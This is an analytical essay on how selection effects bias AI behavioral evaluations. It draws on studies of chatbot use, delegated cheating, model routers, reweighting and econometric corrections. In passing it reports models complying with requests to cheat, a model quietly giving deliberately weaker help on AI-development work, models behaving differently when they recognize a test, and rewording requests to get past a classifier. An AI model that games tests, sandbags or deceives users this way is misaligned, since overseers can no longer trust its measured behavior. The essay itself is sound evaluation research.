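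METR considered several new designs, each with a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to submit all their tasks, but they cost more per hour of work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of the people who rely on AI would refuse to take part, and the study would need more developers to detect the same effect. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks would prevent them from selecting tasks, but the result might not apply to the work they choose for themselves. METR also plans to use records of ordinary work, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone. None of these requires anyone to give up AI, but they lack a randomized comparison between working with it and without it.

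A behavioral evaluation built from the same 800 tasks would also contain too few of the jobs that developers most want to hand to an agent, so any misbehavior specific to those jobs would be rarer in the evaluation than in use.

### How long people talk to a chatbot

Users also decide how much to use a model. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. But participants decided how long to talk. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

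The assigned conditions had small effects. With daily use held constant, people with either voice finished less lonely than people with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with open-ended conversation, personal topics slightly increased loneliness but reduced dependence.

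Participants who talked to the chatbot longer each day finished the study lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this does not show that the chatbot caused the harm. Someone who lost a friend in the second week, for example, might both talk to the chatbot more and finish lonelier, and adjusting for initial scores would not account for that. Fang and colleagues say they cannot establish the cause.

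The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused the drop.

Selection may even have affected the comparison between voice and text. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the assigned mode influenced how long they talked. When the researchers hold daily use constant, they compare voice users with text users who talked for the same time, such as six minutes a day. Six minutes was typical with the engaging voice but long with text, so those text users may have been lonelier or more attached to the chatbot to begin with. Comparing the groups without adjusting for time would avoid this problem, but the result would combine the effect of the voice itself with the effect of talking longer.

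In the trial, automated classifiers judged that the chatbot ignored a user's boundaries, for example by failing to notice discomfort, in 14.2% of its messages with the engaging voice and 3.2% with text. The researchers assigned the modes, so this difference does not come from a certain kind of person preferring voice. Part of it may come from the way people speak, since users can be cut off in a spoken conversation before they finish a thought.

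In an ordinary product, users pick the mode, so the overall rate of such replies would depend on how many people pick each mode and how long they stay in it. In the trial, people stayed longest in the mode with the most of these replies. The rate would also depend on whether people who prefer voice provoke the behavior more or less often than the people whom the researchers assigned to voice. A text-only test would miss these effects.

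### Who asks an AI to cheat

A user can also delegate a task to a model because they would hesitate to do it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether this happens and whether it depends on who delegates. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overreporting. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program to report for them by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train the program on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

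In the first study (597 people), everyone assigned to a program had to use it. In the second (801 people), those assigned to one could use it or report the rolls themselves. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the share who were fully honest. For the second study, the program rows cover only people who chose to use the program.

| Method of reporting | Honest when delegation was compulsory | Honest when people chose to delegate |
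|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person, no program available | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Writing rules | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing example data | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting a dial | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The interface had a very large effect. Köbis and colleagues argue that it is easier to ask for cheating by turning a dial toward profit than by writing a rule that turns a 2 into a 6, because the dial setting is vague and the rule is an explicit instruction to lie.

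Selection seems to have had little effect. About half of the people delegated whichever interface they had, although the researchers had expected the vaguer interfaces to attract more. Those who chose to delegate were also about as honest as those who had no choice. If about 15% of everybody would be honest with the dial, and about 15% of the half who choose to use it are honest, then roughly 15% of the half who don't choose it would be too. In terms of the earlier formula, the chance of entry and the chance of misbehavior were nearly uncorrelated. However, the intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate difference, and the argument holds only if having a choice did not itself change how people behaved.

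The option to keep the task still affects the total amount of cheating. Suppose the half who reported for themselves were as honest as the people who had no program, at about 95%. Then about 55% of everyone offered the dial would be honest (0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 95%), compared with 15% when people had to use it. The compulsory version would give the right rate of cheating for delegated tasks but about twice the actual share of cheaters overall (85% instead of 45%).

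Other experiments have found that dishonest people do prefer machines. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, paid students in Zurich for each successful coin toss they reported. Students assigned to report to a person by call misreported about 8% of their unsuccessful tosses, compared with about 23% for those assigned to an online form. Students who reported to an automated voice cheated nearly as much as those who used the form, so the difference came from the absence of a person rather than the absence of speech.

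The researchers then had new students report one set of tosses under identical conditions and choose whether to report another by call or by form. About half chose each, but students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional success they had claimed in the first set. This probably understates how strongly cheaters preferred the form, because some students with high scores were lucky. The form made people less honest and also attracted people who were already less honest, so a company would see more cheating through a form that customers had chosen than through one it had assigned to them.

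The two sets of experiments may have had conflicting results because participants had different alternatives to the machine. In Zurich, participants who avoided the machine talked to a person. In the die-roll experiments, people who did not delegate still reported to a computer, so a dishonest person had less reason to prefer the program.

The share of people who delegate also varies more in other settings. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants in several economic games could let an AI decide for them. When other players could see the delegation, participants delegated 24% of decisions in a game where both players gain most by cooperating, but 51% of decisions about whether to trust another player with money. An entry rate measured in one situation is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another, even when the AI and the way of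 delegating are the same.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language. The writers said that 55 of their instructions to a machine, or 14%, asked for maximum cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, carried out 98% of these, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. People hired to follow such instructions mostly refused, though complying would have earned them more.

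A test of these models would measure the conditional rate of 98%. The amount of cheating also depends on the 14%, which the interface designer can change without altering the model. If the die-roll results carried over, replacing the text box with a dial would produce many more dishonest reports without changing the model's compliance.

Two further findings suggest that selection could become stronger over time. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, and honest participants were the most likely to say so. If they acted on this preference, the people still delegating would be less honest on average. When participants could pick an agent after seeing its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones. A user with several models to choose from may also pick one that cheats. The average over all models would then understate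 how often users get a dishonest one.

### How a router decides which model answers

In many products, software makes part of the choice of model for the user. Before any model answers, a router examines the request, and often the conversation so far. It estimates the request's type or difficulty, then uses a rule to choose a model based on that estimate.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router designed mainly to balance speed against quality. The product contained a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and smaller versions of each that took over when users reached a usage limit. The router chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the request needed tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

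Such a router gives the two models different work. If models misbehave more on difficult tasks, as they did on OpenAI's hardest hacking problems, the reasoning model will have a higher rate of misbehavior in the company's records than the fast one, even if both would behave identically on the same tasks. The division of work also changes over time, because OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred. A model's observed rate could therefore rise or fall without any change to the model.

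Routers can also sort requests by sensitivity. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, even if the user had picked a different model. Testing the model those users picked would not show what responses they received when they seemed distressed.

The clearest example of routing by risk is the automatic switch from Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, the switch also covered chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch and that users were told each time. Anthropic had set the classifiers, the AI systems that check each request, to be cautious, so they also caught harmless requests. Axios reports in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that some legitimate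 scientific and security work would also go to Opus, and that Anthropic expected this to decline.

Silicon Canals, a news site, reported that when Fable 5 detected work on building advanced language models, it initially gave deliberately less effective help without notifying the user or switching to Opus. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An outside tester could have mistaken this weaker help for a lack of ability. Anthropic later replaced the safeguard with a switch to an Opus model.

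Users also respond to routers. If people want to return to Fable after a switch, Anthropic advises them to edit their earlier message, because the original may trigger the classifier again. Some requests therefore reach Fable only in a reworded form. A test with the original wording would measure Fable's response to a message it never receives in the app, and would omit the reworded one.

### Diverting the riskiest 2% of requests

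To see how such a router changes a model's misbehavior rate, suppose a product receives a million requests, 2% of them risky. Model A misbehaves in 10% of risky requests and 0.1% of ordinary ones. If it answers every request, it misbehaves 2,000 times on risky requests and 980 times on ordinary ones, an overall rate of 0.298%.

The company then adds a router that sends every risky request to model B. Model A now misbehaves in 980 of 980,000 requests, or 0.1%. Its observed rate has fallen by two-thirds, but its conditional rates are unchanged, and it would still misbehave in 10% of risky requests if it received any. Whether users are better off depends entirely on how model B handles the risky requests.

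| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Model A's observed rate | Misbehavior per million requests, whole product |
|---|---|---|
| Model A answers everything | 0.298% | 2,980 |
| Risky requests go to B, which misbehaves in 5% of them | 0.1% | 1,980 |
| Risky requests go to B, which misbehaves in 10% of them | 0.1% | 2,980 |
| Risky requests go to B, which misbehaves in 20% of them | 0.1% | 4,980 |

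The router also makes model B look worse. Suppose B has the same conditional rates of misbehavior as A and already handles a million ordinary requests in another product, where it misbehaves 1,000 times. The diverted requests add 2,000 cases of misbehavior, which raises B's observed rate from 0.1% to 0.294%. Someone who compared the two models' records would conclude that B misbehaves almost three times as often as A, although they behave identically.

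Real routers make mistakes. If this one caught only 90% of the risky requests, model A would still receive 2,000 of them. At the 10% rate measured on all risky requests, that would add 200 cases of misbehavior. But the requests the router misses are not a random sample. They may come from people who have learned to disguise what they want, and model A may also be more likely to misbehave when a request is disguised. If it misbehaved in 30% of the missed requests, there would be 600 cases, three times the estimate.

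### Testing a model and testing a system

A model-level test sends prompts directly to one model. A system-level test sends them through the product as a user would, with its router, classifiers and standing instructions, and scores whatever comes back. In the invented example, A would misbehave in 10% of cases in a model-level test on risky prompts. A system-level test on the same prompts would measure B's rate, which could be 5% or 20%, because B answers them.

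*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers of Fable 5 had to choose between counting refusals as failures and letting Opus answer the refused questions. Through the API, a flagged question produced a refusal unless the tester had arranged for Opus to answer it. In Claude Code, Opus answered automatically, and the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer. The testing company Vals AI published scores both ways. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93% when Opus answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions in the 93% result, which was published under Fable's name.

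The 93% reflects the accuracy a user of the app would get, and the 56% what a customer would get through the API without a fallback. Neither is Fable's own accuracy on all the questions, which could be measured only by testing it on the refused questions without the classifiers. These tests measured ability, but tests of behavior have the same problem. If a tester counted the lies in the answers behind the 93%, many of them could be Opus's.

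Anthropic's reports use both kinds of test. Anthropic measured the alignment of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable for how the model responds to a given prompt, but users of the two versions may not see misbehavior equally often. At launch, Mythos 5 went to a small group of security specialists, who send many of the requests that the classifiers on Fable 5 divert. For each test of the later 5.1 versions, Anthropic used either Mythos to measure underlying capabilities or Fable to match what general users experience, and noted which it had used. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than without that product's safety instructions, a difference that only a system-level test can detect.

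The system-level result is the relevant one for forecasting what users will experience, but it can hide a dangerous model behind a good router. If model B never misbehaved, the product in the invented example would have only 980 cases of misbehavior per million requests, and the system-level results would not show that model A misbehaves in 10% of risky requests. That rate would matter as soon as someone found a way past the router, or the company gave selected customers direct access to model A, as Anthropic does with Mythos. A company deciding whether to relax its classifiers therefore needs the model-level result, because model A would then receive requests that it does not currently receive.

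A system-level result also becomes outdated when the company changes the router. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated its biology classifier for Fable 5 and 5.1 in its own apps and platform, with other companies' cloud services to follow.

Even a system-level test cannot show whether risky prompts make up 2% of requests or 0.02%, so a forecast still requires records of use.

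## Methods of correcting for selection

An evaluator who has records of how an AI system is used can try to correct a biased test instead of building a new one. Some corrections change how much each situation counts. Others adjust for hidden differences between test cases and the cases that arise in use, but these corrections need stronger assumptions or a second experiment.

### Reweighting test results

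Reweighting makes each test item count in proportion to how common its situation is in deployment. Let e(s) be the share of the test that consists of situation s, let q(s) be the entry rate, and let y be 1 if the model misbehaves on an item and 0 if it does not. For a test with n items:

estimated deployed rate = (1/n) × Σ [q(s) / e(s)] × y, summed over all items

Situation s supplies a share e(s) of the items. Weighting each item by q(s)/e(s) cancels e(s), so the situation contributes q(s) times its measured rate. This removes the weighting error.

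In Anthropic's guidance data, relationship questions made up 12% of conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, compared with about 7% for everything else. A test with half its items on relationships would give an overall rate of about 16%. To correct this estimate, the evaluator weights each relationship result by 0.12/0.5 = 0.24 and each other result by 0.88/0.5 = 1.76, then averages across all items. This gives about 9%, the overall rate in the guidance data.

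Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every situation that occurs in deployment also occurs in the test. It cannot correct for a situation the test omits, and it works almost as poorly for one the test barely includes. If a situation makes up 20% of use but only one of 1,000 test items, that item has a weight of 200, and its result alone moves the estimate by 20 percentage points.

Reweighting also requires that assigned and chosen cases of the same situation do not differ in hidden ways. In the invented example of the agent and the log, the evaluator forecast 60 deletions instead of 180 despite already having the right entry rate, so reweighting could not have corrected the forecast.

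A developer that does not know the weights can compare earlier models' test scores with their real rates. The researchers behind *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* did this for OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts, with a separate line for each behavior:

log(real rate) = slope × log(test failure rate) + constant

Each line was fitted to only three earlier models, which is too few to determine it well. On harassment, these models failed 24.1%, 29.4% and 19.0% of the test, and their real rates were 32, 70 and 56 cases per 100,000 replies. A line fitted to those points forecasts about 48 for GPT-5.4, whose real rate was 63. On most behaviors, this method did worse than replay.

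### Reweighting a model's own outputs

The same arithmetic can estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a fixed question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made an unsafe version of each model they tested by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and multiplied each harmful one by

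weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as 0.001. This method also requires overlap, meaning that the unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can.

The method matched estimates from ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Such small probabilities matter because testing one answer per question misses most of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it produced only its most likely answer. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

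Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the questions without trying to trick anyone. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the open model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. The chance was 19% for the most effective of 25 rewordings. A label such as "asks how to spread xenophobia" can therefore cover questions with very different rates of harmful answers, and an evaluator who reweights by such labels may leave most of the difference uncorrected.

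These estimates are conditional rates for particular questions and do not measure how often people ask those questions. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm. Two later papers, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), continue this line of work, the second for models whose internals the tester cannot see.

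This kind of reweighting could also correct for selection by the model if it were applied to whole trajectories. An evaluator would sample runs from an altered agent that opens the folder more often, then weight each run by its probability under the original agent. Each run would include both the steps that led to the folder and what the agent did there, so the evaluator would not have to assume that the two are unrelated.

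Long trajectories are difficult to reweight because a trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight is almost 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before replying.

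### Sampling risky cases more heavily

Stratified sampling divides traffic into groups, or strata, and draws more cases from the groups where failures are likely. If W is a group's share of traffic and r is the failure rate found in it, then

overall rate = Σ W × r, summed over the groups

Suppose a classifier marks 0.1% of conversations as risky. Severe failures happen in one in 1,000 of those and one in 10 million of the rest, or about 1.1 per million overall. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would probably contain none. If the evaluator instead draws 50,000 conversations from each group, the risky half should contain about 50 failures. Multiplying that group's failure rate by 0.1% gives one failure per million conversations, with a standard error of about 14%.

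The other 50,000 conversations will almost certainly contain no failures. The failure rate in that group could then be as high as 3/50,000, or 60 per million, by the rule used for the sabotage tests. The evaluator has measured the risky group's contribution quite precisely but cannot rule out a contribution 60 times as large from conversations the classifier labeled safe. To rule that out, the evaluator needs either a very large sample of ordinary conversations or independent evidence that the classifier misses very little.

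Weighting also requires knowing each case's chance of being drawn. Tests built from difficult prompts contain many risky cases too, but if nobody knows how likely each prompt was to be included, weighting can't convert the score into a rate for ordinary use.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

A test of 1,000 questions may produce no failures even if 100,000 questions would produce several. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures from questions that had not yet caused any. They estimated each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it is a failure. They then measured how fast the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of questions grows.

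Their method converts p to a score, −log(−log p). A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. If Q(n) is the score that one question in n exceeds, then

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Jones and colleagues estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line.

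Suppose that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in questions, to 2.67 for one question in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. In a deployment with 100,000 questions, the most dangerous one would therefore have about a 1.7% chance of causing the behavior each time somebody asked it.

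Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with machine-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, though only on multiple-choice questions.

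The method assumes that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, but they note that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may use it in new settings. Either change could make the line a poor predictor of behavior in deployment. The ten highest scores also vary by chance from one test to the next.

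A good forecast for the worst question does not give the overall failure rate. Jones and colleagues separately estimate the chance of at least one failure, which can be high even when each question is unlikely to cause one. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Choice by expected gain

The methods so far treat cases of the same situation as alike, whether an evaluator assigned them or something selected them. Andrew Roy, a British economist, described in 1951 why this can fail. In Roy's model, people can hunt rabbits or catch trout, and each takes the occupation that pays that person more. If Y₁ is what somebody would earn from fishing and Y₀ from hunting, that person fishes when

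Y₁ − Y₀ > 0

In a simple example, three people would earn 10, 6 and 2 from fishing, an average of 6, and each would earn 5 from hunting. If they each choose the work that pays more, the first two fish and earn an average of 8. If they would instead earn 12, 5 and 1 from hunting, the best fisher hunts and the other two earn an average of 4 from fishing. The observed average is too high in the first case and too low in the second, although each person's potential earnings from fishing are the same in both. The opposite results for dishonesty among future Danish and Indian officials could arise in the same way.

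*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in the Presence of Self-Selection* (2019) applies the idea beyond earnings, to any program or treatment that people may enter because of how they expect it to affect them. The same bias arises with an AI agent, even one that expects no gain, if something about a run affects both whether the agent opens the folder and whether it deletes the log.

### Heckman's two-step correction

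James Heckman's correction estimates this hidden connection from data. He developed it to study married women's wages, in the working paper *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977; final version 1979). Researchers see wages only for women who work, and these women may differ from the rest in ways that no survey records.

Researchers can also introduce selection through their own choices, such as keeping only families that stayed together throughout a survey. An evaluator creates the same problem by dropping every run in which a model refused or ran out of space.

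The correction uses two equations. One describes entry and the other describes behavior:

a case enters if c + u > 0

y = b + v, observed only if the case enters

Here c and b are the parts that recorded facts, such as the type of task, can predict, and u and v are the hidden parts. In the wage study, y is the wage. For an agent, y could be a score from 0 to 100 for how badly the agent behaves in a run.

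Heckman assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of a bell curve, with correlation ρ. The scale of u is set so that its standard deviation is 1, and σ is the standard deviation of v. Then v equals ρσ × u plus a remainder unrelated to u. Cases enter only when u is above −c, so the average u among them is above zero. For a bell curve, that average is

λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c)

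where φ(c) is the height of the curve at c and Φ(c) is the area to its left, which is also the share of cases that enter. The average behavior among the cases that enter is therefore

average y = b + ρσ × λ(c)

An analyst who leaves out the last term attributes its effect to other variables. In Heckman's example, having children affects whether a woman works, so it can appear to lower wages even if it has no effect on them.

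The first step is to estimate c from all cases, including those that did not enter, and calculate λ. The second is to fit the equation for y to the cases that entered, with λ as an additional variable. If the coefficient on λ is zero, hidden differences have not biased the result. A company that keeps only the logs of runs that opened the folder cannot do the first step unless it knows the entry rate from another source.

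The second step works well only with a variable that affects entry but has no direct effect on behavior. Suppose one version of a product lists the log folder on its first screen and another does not, and nothing else differs. The agent opens the folder in 50% of runs of the first version and 10% of runs of the second, so λ is 0.80 and 1.75. Among the runs that open it, the average score for bad behavior is 48 in the first version and 57.5 in the second. That gives two equations:

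48 = b + 0.80 × ρσ

57.5 = b + 1.75 × ρσ

The solution is ρσ = 10 and b = 40, so an average run would score 40 if the evaluator placed it in the folder. Under a new design in which only 1% of runs opened the folder, λ would be about 2.67, and those runs would average about 67.

The second version alone would give one equation with two unknowns. If c varies with the type of task, the curvature of λ can in principle still separate the two unknowns. But λ is nearly linear in c, rising from 0.80 to 1.14 to 1.53 as c falls from 0 to −0.5 to −1. If the type of task also affects behavior directly, that effect is therefore very hard to distinguish from selection in the data.

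No test can fully confirm that the variable affects only entry. A folder on the first screen might change the agent's behavior directly by suggesting that it is free to edit the contents. The bell curve is also an assumption, and the correction can produce implausible results. Heckman, who invented it, found strong evidence of selection bias in how many hours women worked but little in their wages. After the correction, a 1% rise in wages appeared to increase hours by 4.5%, which he considered too much.

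Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021), in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models*, provide software for cases with no suitable entry variable. The analyst sets the correlation ρ to several values and sees how much the result changes. In the second version of the product, if σ is 20, the average score for all runs would be 40 with ρ at 0.5, 57.5 with ρ at 0 and 75 with ρ at −0.5. The analyst must then argue for one of these values of ρ on other grounds.

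The two-step method also works better for scores than for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an agent deleted a file. Related models handle yes-or-no outcomes but need similar assumptions.

### Bounds when no entry variable exists

The economist Charles Manski took a different approach, which gives a range that makes no assumption about the hidden differences. If a share α of runs enter a situation and a share p of those misbehave, the rate for all runs, if all had to enter, is

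forced rate = α × p + (1 − α) × (rate among the rest if forced)

Suppose a share α of runs enter the task, and a share p of those misbehave. Nobody has observed how often the remaining runs would misbehave if forced to enter, but that rate must be between 0 and 1. The misbehavior rate if every run were forced to enter is therefore between αp and αp + (1 − α). If 10% of runs enter and 80% of those misbehave, the range is 8% to 98%. It is this wide because 90% of runs never entered, and collecting more runs of the same kind will not narrow it.

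An AI evaluator usually has the opposite problem, since the forced rate F is known and p is not. The same equation then gives bounds on αp, the share of all runs that enter and misbehave:

αp is at least F + α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of F and α

In the log example, F was 30% and 200 tasks in a million reached the folder, so the number of deletions could be anywhere from 0 to 200. That range includes the original forecast of 60 and the 6 and 180 that resulted from different kinds of selection. The bounds are much more useful when most runs enter. If 80% enter and F is 30%, p must be between 12.5% and 37.5%.

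An evaluator can narrow the range by making an assumption that others can judge. For example, if runs that open the folder are at least as inclined to delete the log as the average run, there will be between 60 and 200 deletions. All these ranges are valid only if the entry rate is correct. If 2,000 tasks reach the folder instead of 200, the upper limit rises to 2,000.

### Experiments with a forced arm and a free arm

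The most direct way to learn about hidden differences is to run an experiment in which some participants choose whether to enter a situation. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed adding such a group to an ordinary randomized experiment. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant to enter the situation, stay out of it or choose freely.

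Leeper (2016), in *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, gives the formulas. Let "in", "out" and "free" be the average outcomes in the three groups, and let α be the share of the free group that enters. Then:

effect on those who would enter = (free − out) / α

effect on those who would stay out = (in − free) / (1 − α)

Random assignment gives each group about the same mix of people who would enter and people who would not. Those who would stay out have the same experience in either group, so any difference between the free group and the group kept out must come from the share α who enter. Dividing the difference by α gives the effect on them. The other formula follows from the same reasoning.

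In an invented test of an agent, the results might look like this:

| Group of runs | Enter the situation | Misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Forced in | 100% | 30% |
| Kept out | 0% | 0% |
| Free to choose | 10% | 8% |

The rate among the 10% of runs that would enter is (8% − 0%) / 0.1 = 80%. Among the other 90%, if forced to enter, it is (30% − 8%) / 0.9, or about 24%. The forced test alone gives 30%, which greatly understates the rate for runs that enter in practice.

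Here the free group alone is enough to estimate the 80%, because no run misbehaves outside the situation. The forced group is needed to estimate the 24% rate among runs that would otherwise stay out, which matters if the product changes. Suppose a new feature raises the entry rate from 10% to 30%. If the additional runs resemble the average run that used to stay out, the share of all runs that misbehave rises from 8% to about 13%. Applying the 80% rate to every run that enters would instead put that share at 24%.

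The additional runs may not be typical, because runs that almost entered before may be more likely to misbehave than runs that never would have entered. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2026) proposes a design for studying political messages that estimates how their effect varies with a person's tendency to choose to watch them. A similar design could measure how likely an agent's additional runs are to misbehave.

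Dividing by a small α magnifies chance errors. The online guide to Leeper's software reanalyzes ratings of the politicians John McCain and Barack Obama from Gaines and Kuklinski's experiment. Among Democrats inclined to choose the treatment, it lowered ratings of McCain by an estimated 10 points, with a standard error of 9.7 points. Rare entry is an even greater problem for AI tests. If an agent opens a folder in 200 tasks out of a million, a free group of 1,000 runs will probably contain no cases, and it would take about 500,000 runs to get 100.

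Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, extended the design to choices with more than two options. They also examined whether researchers can simply ask people what they would choose. In their experiment, 3,023 American adults said which television program they would watch. The researchers then randomly selected who could pick a program and who had to watch an assigned one.

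When free to choose, 91% of people who had said they would pick an entertainment show did so, compared with 78% of those who had said they would pick news from the opposing political side. This mismatch between stated and actual choices affected the conclusions. An analysis based on stated choices suggested that opposing news lowered opinions of the media even among people who preferred to watch it. When Knox and colleagues used actual choices, they could give only a range for this effect, and the range was centered on zero.

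They also concluded that researchers who don't trust stated preferences cannot learn from the forced group alone how the effect differs between people who would choose an option and people who would not. Asking a model whether it would open a folder is probably not a safe substitute for letting it choose, because models' answers to an exit question can change with the order of the options.

The formulas are valid only if a situation affects a participant the same way whether the participant chose it or had to enter it, an assumption Knox and colleagues call no design effect. A person who resents having no choice, for example, might behave differently. Participants must also not affect one another. Agents that share a message board, as about 1,200 did during OpenAI's hacking evaluation, would violate this assumption.

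### What carries over from people to models

In experiments on people, the hidden differences are often lasting traits, such as generosity. All runs of one AI model use the same weights, so the hidden differences between them come from the task, the history of the run and chance. The 10% of runs that enter the situation in the invented test are therefore not a separate kind of agent, and changing the tasks could change which runs enter it.

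This gives evaluators an advantage, because they can copy much of what makes one run different from another. An evaluator with complete records can restart a model from the moment it opened the folder, with the same messages, files and reasoning, whereas nobody can return a person to the exact state in which they decided to avoid a fundraiser. Reruns from that point give the right conditional rate for that model without statistical correction. Starting a new model from the same records can cause what the replay study measured as prefix error, because the new model would have reached the folder by different steps.

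Evaluators can also run several copies of the same case from each starting point, letting the model continue freely in some and placing it in the situation in others. If the model has no memory of other runs, one run can't influence another. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, people who played the compulsory dictator game first may have been influenced by it when they later decided whether to play.

Suppose that from a tenth of the starting points, the agent opens the folder in 80% of free copies and deletes the log in 90% of forced ones. From the others, it opens the folder in 2% and deletes the log in 20%. The average forced rate is 27%. To estimate the rate among runs that enter, the evaluator weights each starting point by its entry rate:

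(0.1 × 80% × 90% + 0.9 × 2% × 20%) / (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 2%) = 77%

This method doesn't require a bell curve or a special entry variable, but it does assume that, among copies with the same starting point, those that open the folder on their own are no more inclined to delete the log than those forced to open it. This assumption can fail if the model decides after the starting point to hide its mistake and opens the folder for that reason. Starting the copies later in the run reduces the error.

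Companies can also create the entry variable that Heckman's method needs, because they control the routers. Economists rarely have this control over who enters a job or neighborhood. If a router sends requests with high risk scores to model B and the rest to model A, the company could randomly apply either a strict threshold or a slightly looser one to each request. If the looser threshold sends A 5,000 more requests per million and A misbehaves in 250 more cases per million, then A misbehaves in 250/5,000, or 5%, of the requests between the two thresholds. This estimate applies only to borderline requests, and A might behave much worse on the riskiest ones.

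Users complicate this experiment because they adapt. If they notice that the router has switched models and reword their requests, the threshold changes what they send as well as which model answers. A short experiment would also miss habits that take months to develop. Evaluators cannot rerun users, so they face the same difficulties as economists when they study questions such as which tasks people delegate. Heckman's method or Manski's bounds may be the best available for these questions.

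Models that recognize tests violate the assumption of no design effect. Suppose the true forced rate in the invented test is 45%, but the agent misbehaves in only 30% of forced runs because being placed in the situation looks artificial. If the free group's rate is still 8%, the evaluator would calculate that runs that stay out would misbehave 24% of the time if forced, instead of the correct 41%. If the agent also recognizes the free version as a test, the entry rate may be wrong too.

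Using different model versions in different groups would also distort the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the version fixed during a study. Those guidelines are for trials that give people access to AI, but the advice applies equally to experiments on models.

### Which methods AI researchers have used

Researchers have applied several of the methods for rare behavior to language models. Angell and colleagues reweighted outputs to estimate harmful answers, sycophancy and invented facts in open models, and used extreme-value statistics to predict the worst risk among reworded questions they had held back. Jones and colleagues forecast misuse and power-seeking answers in Claude models. In each case, the test questions and the questions being predicted came from the same source, so the results do not show how well the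 methods handle selection in deployment.

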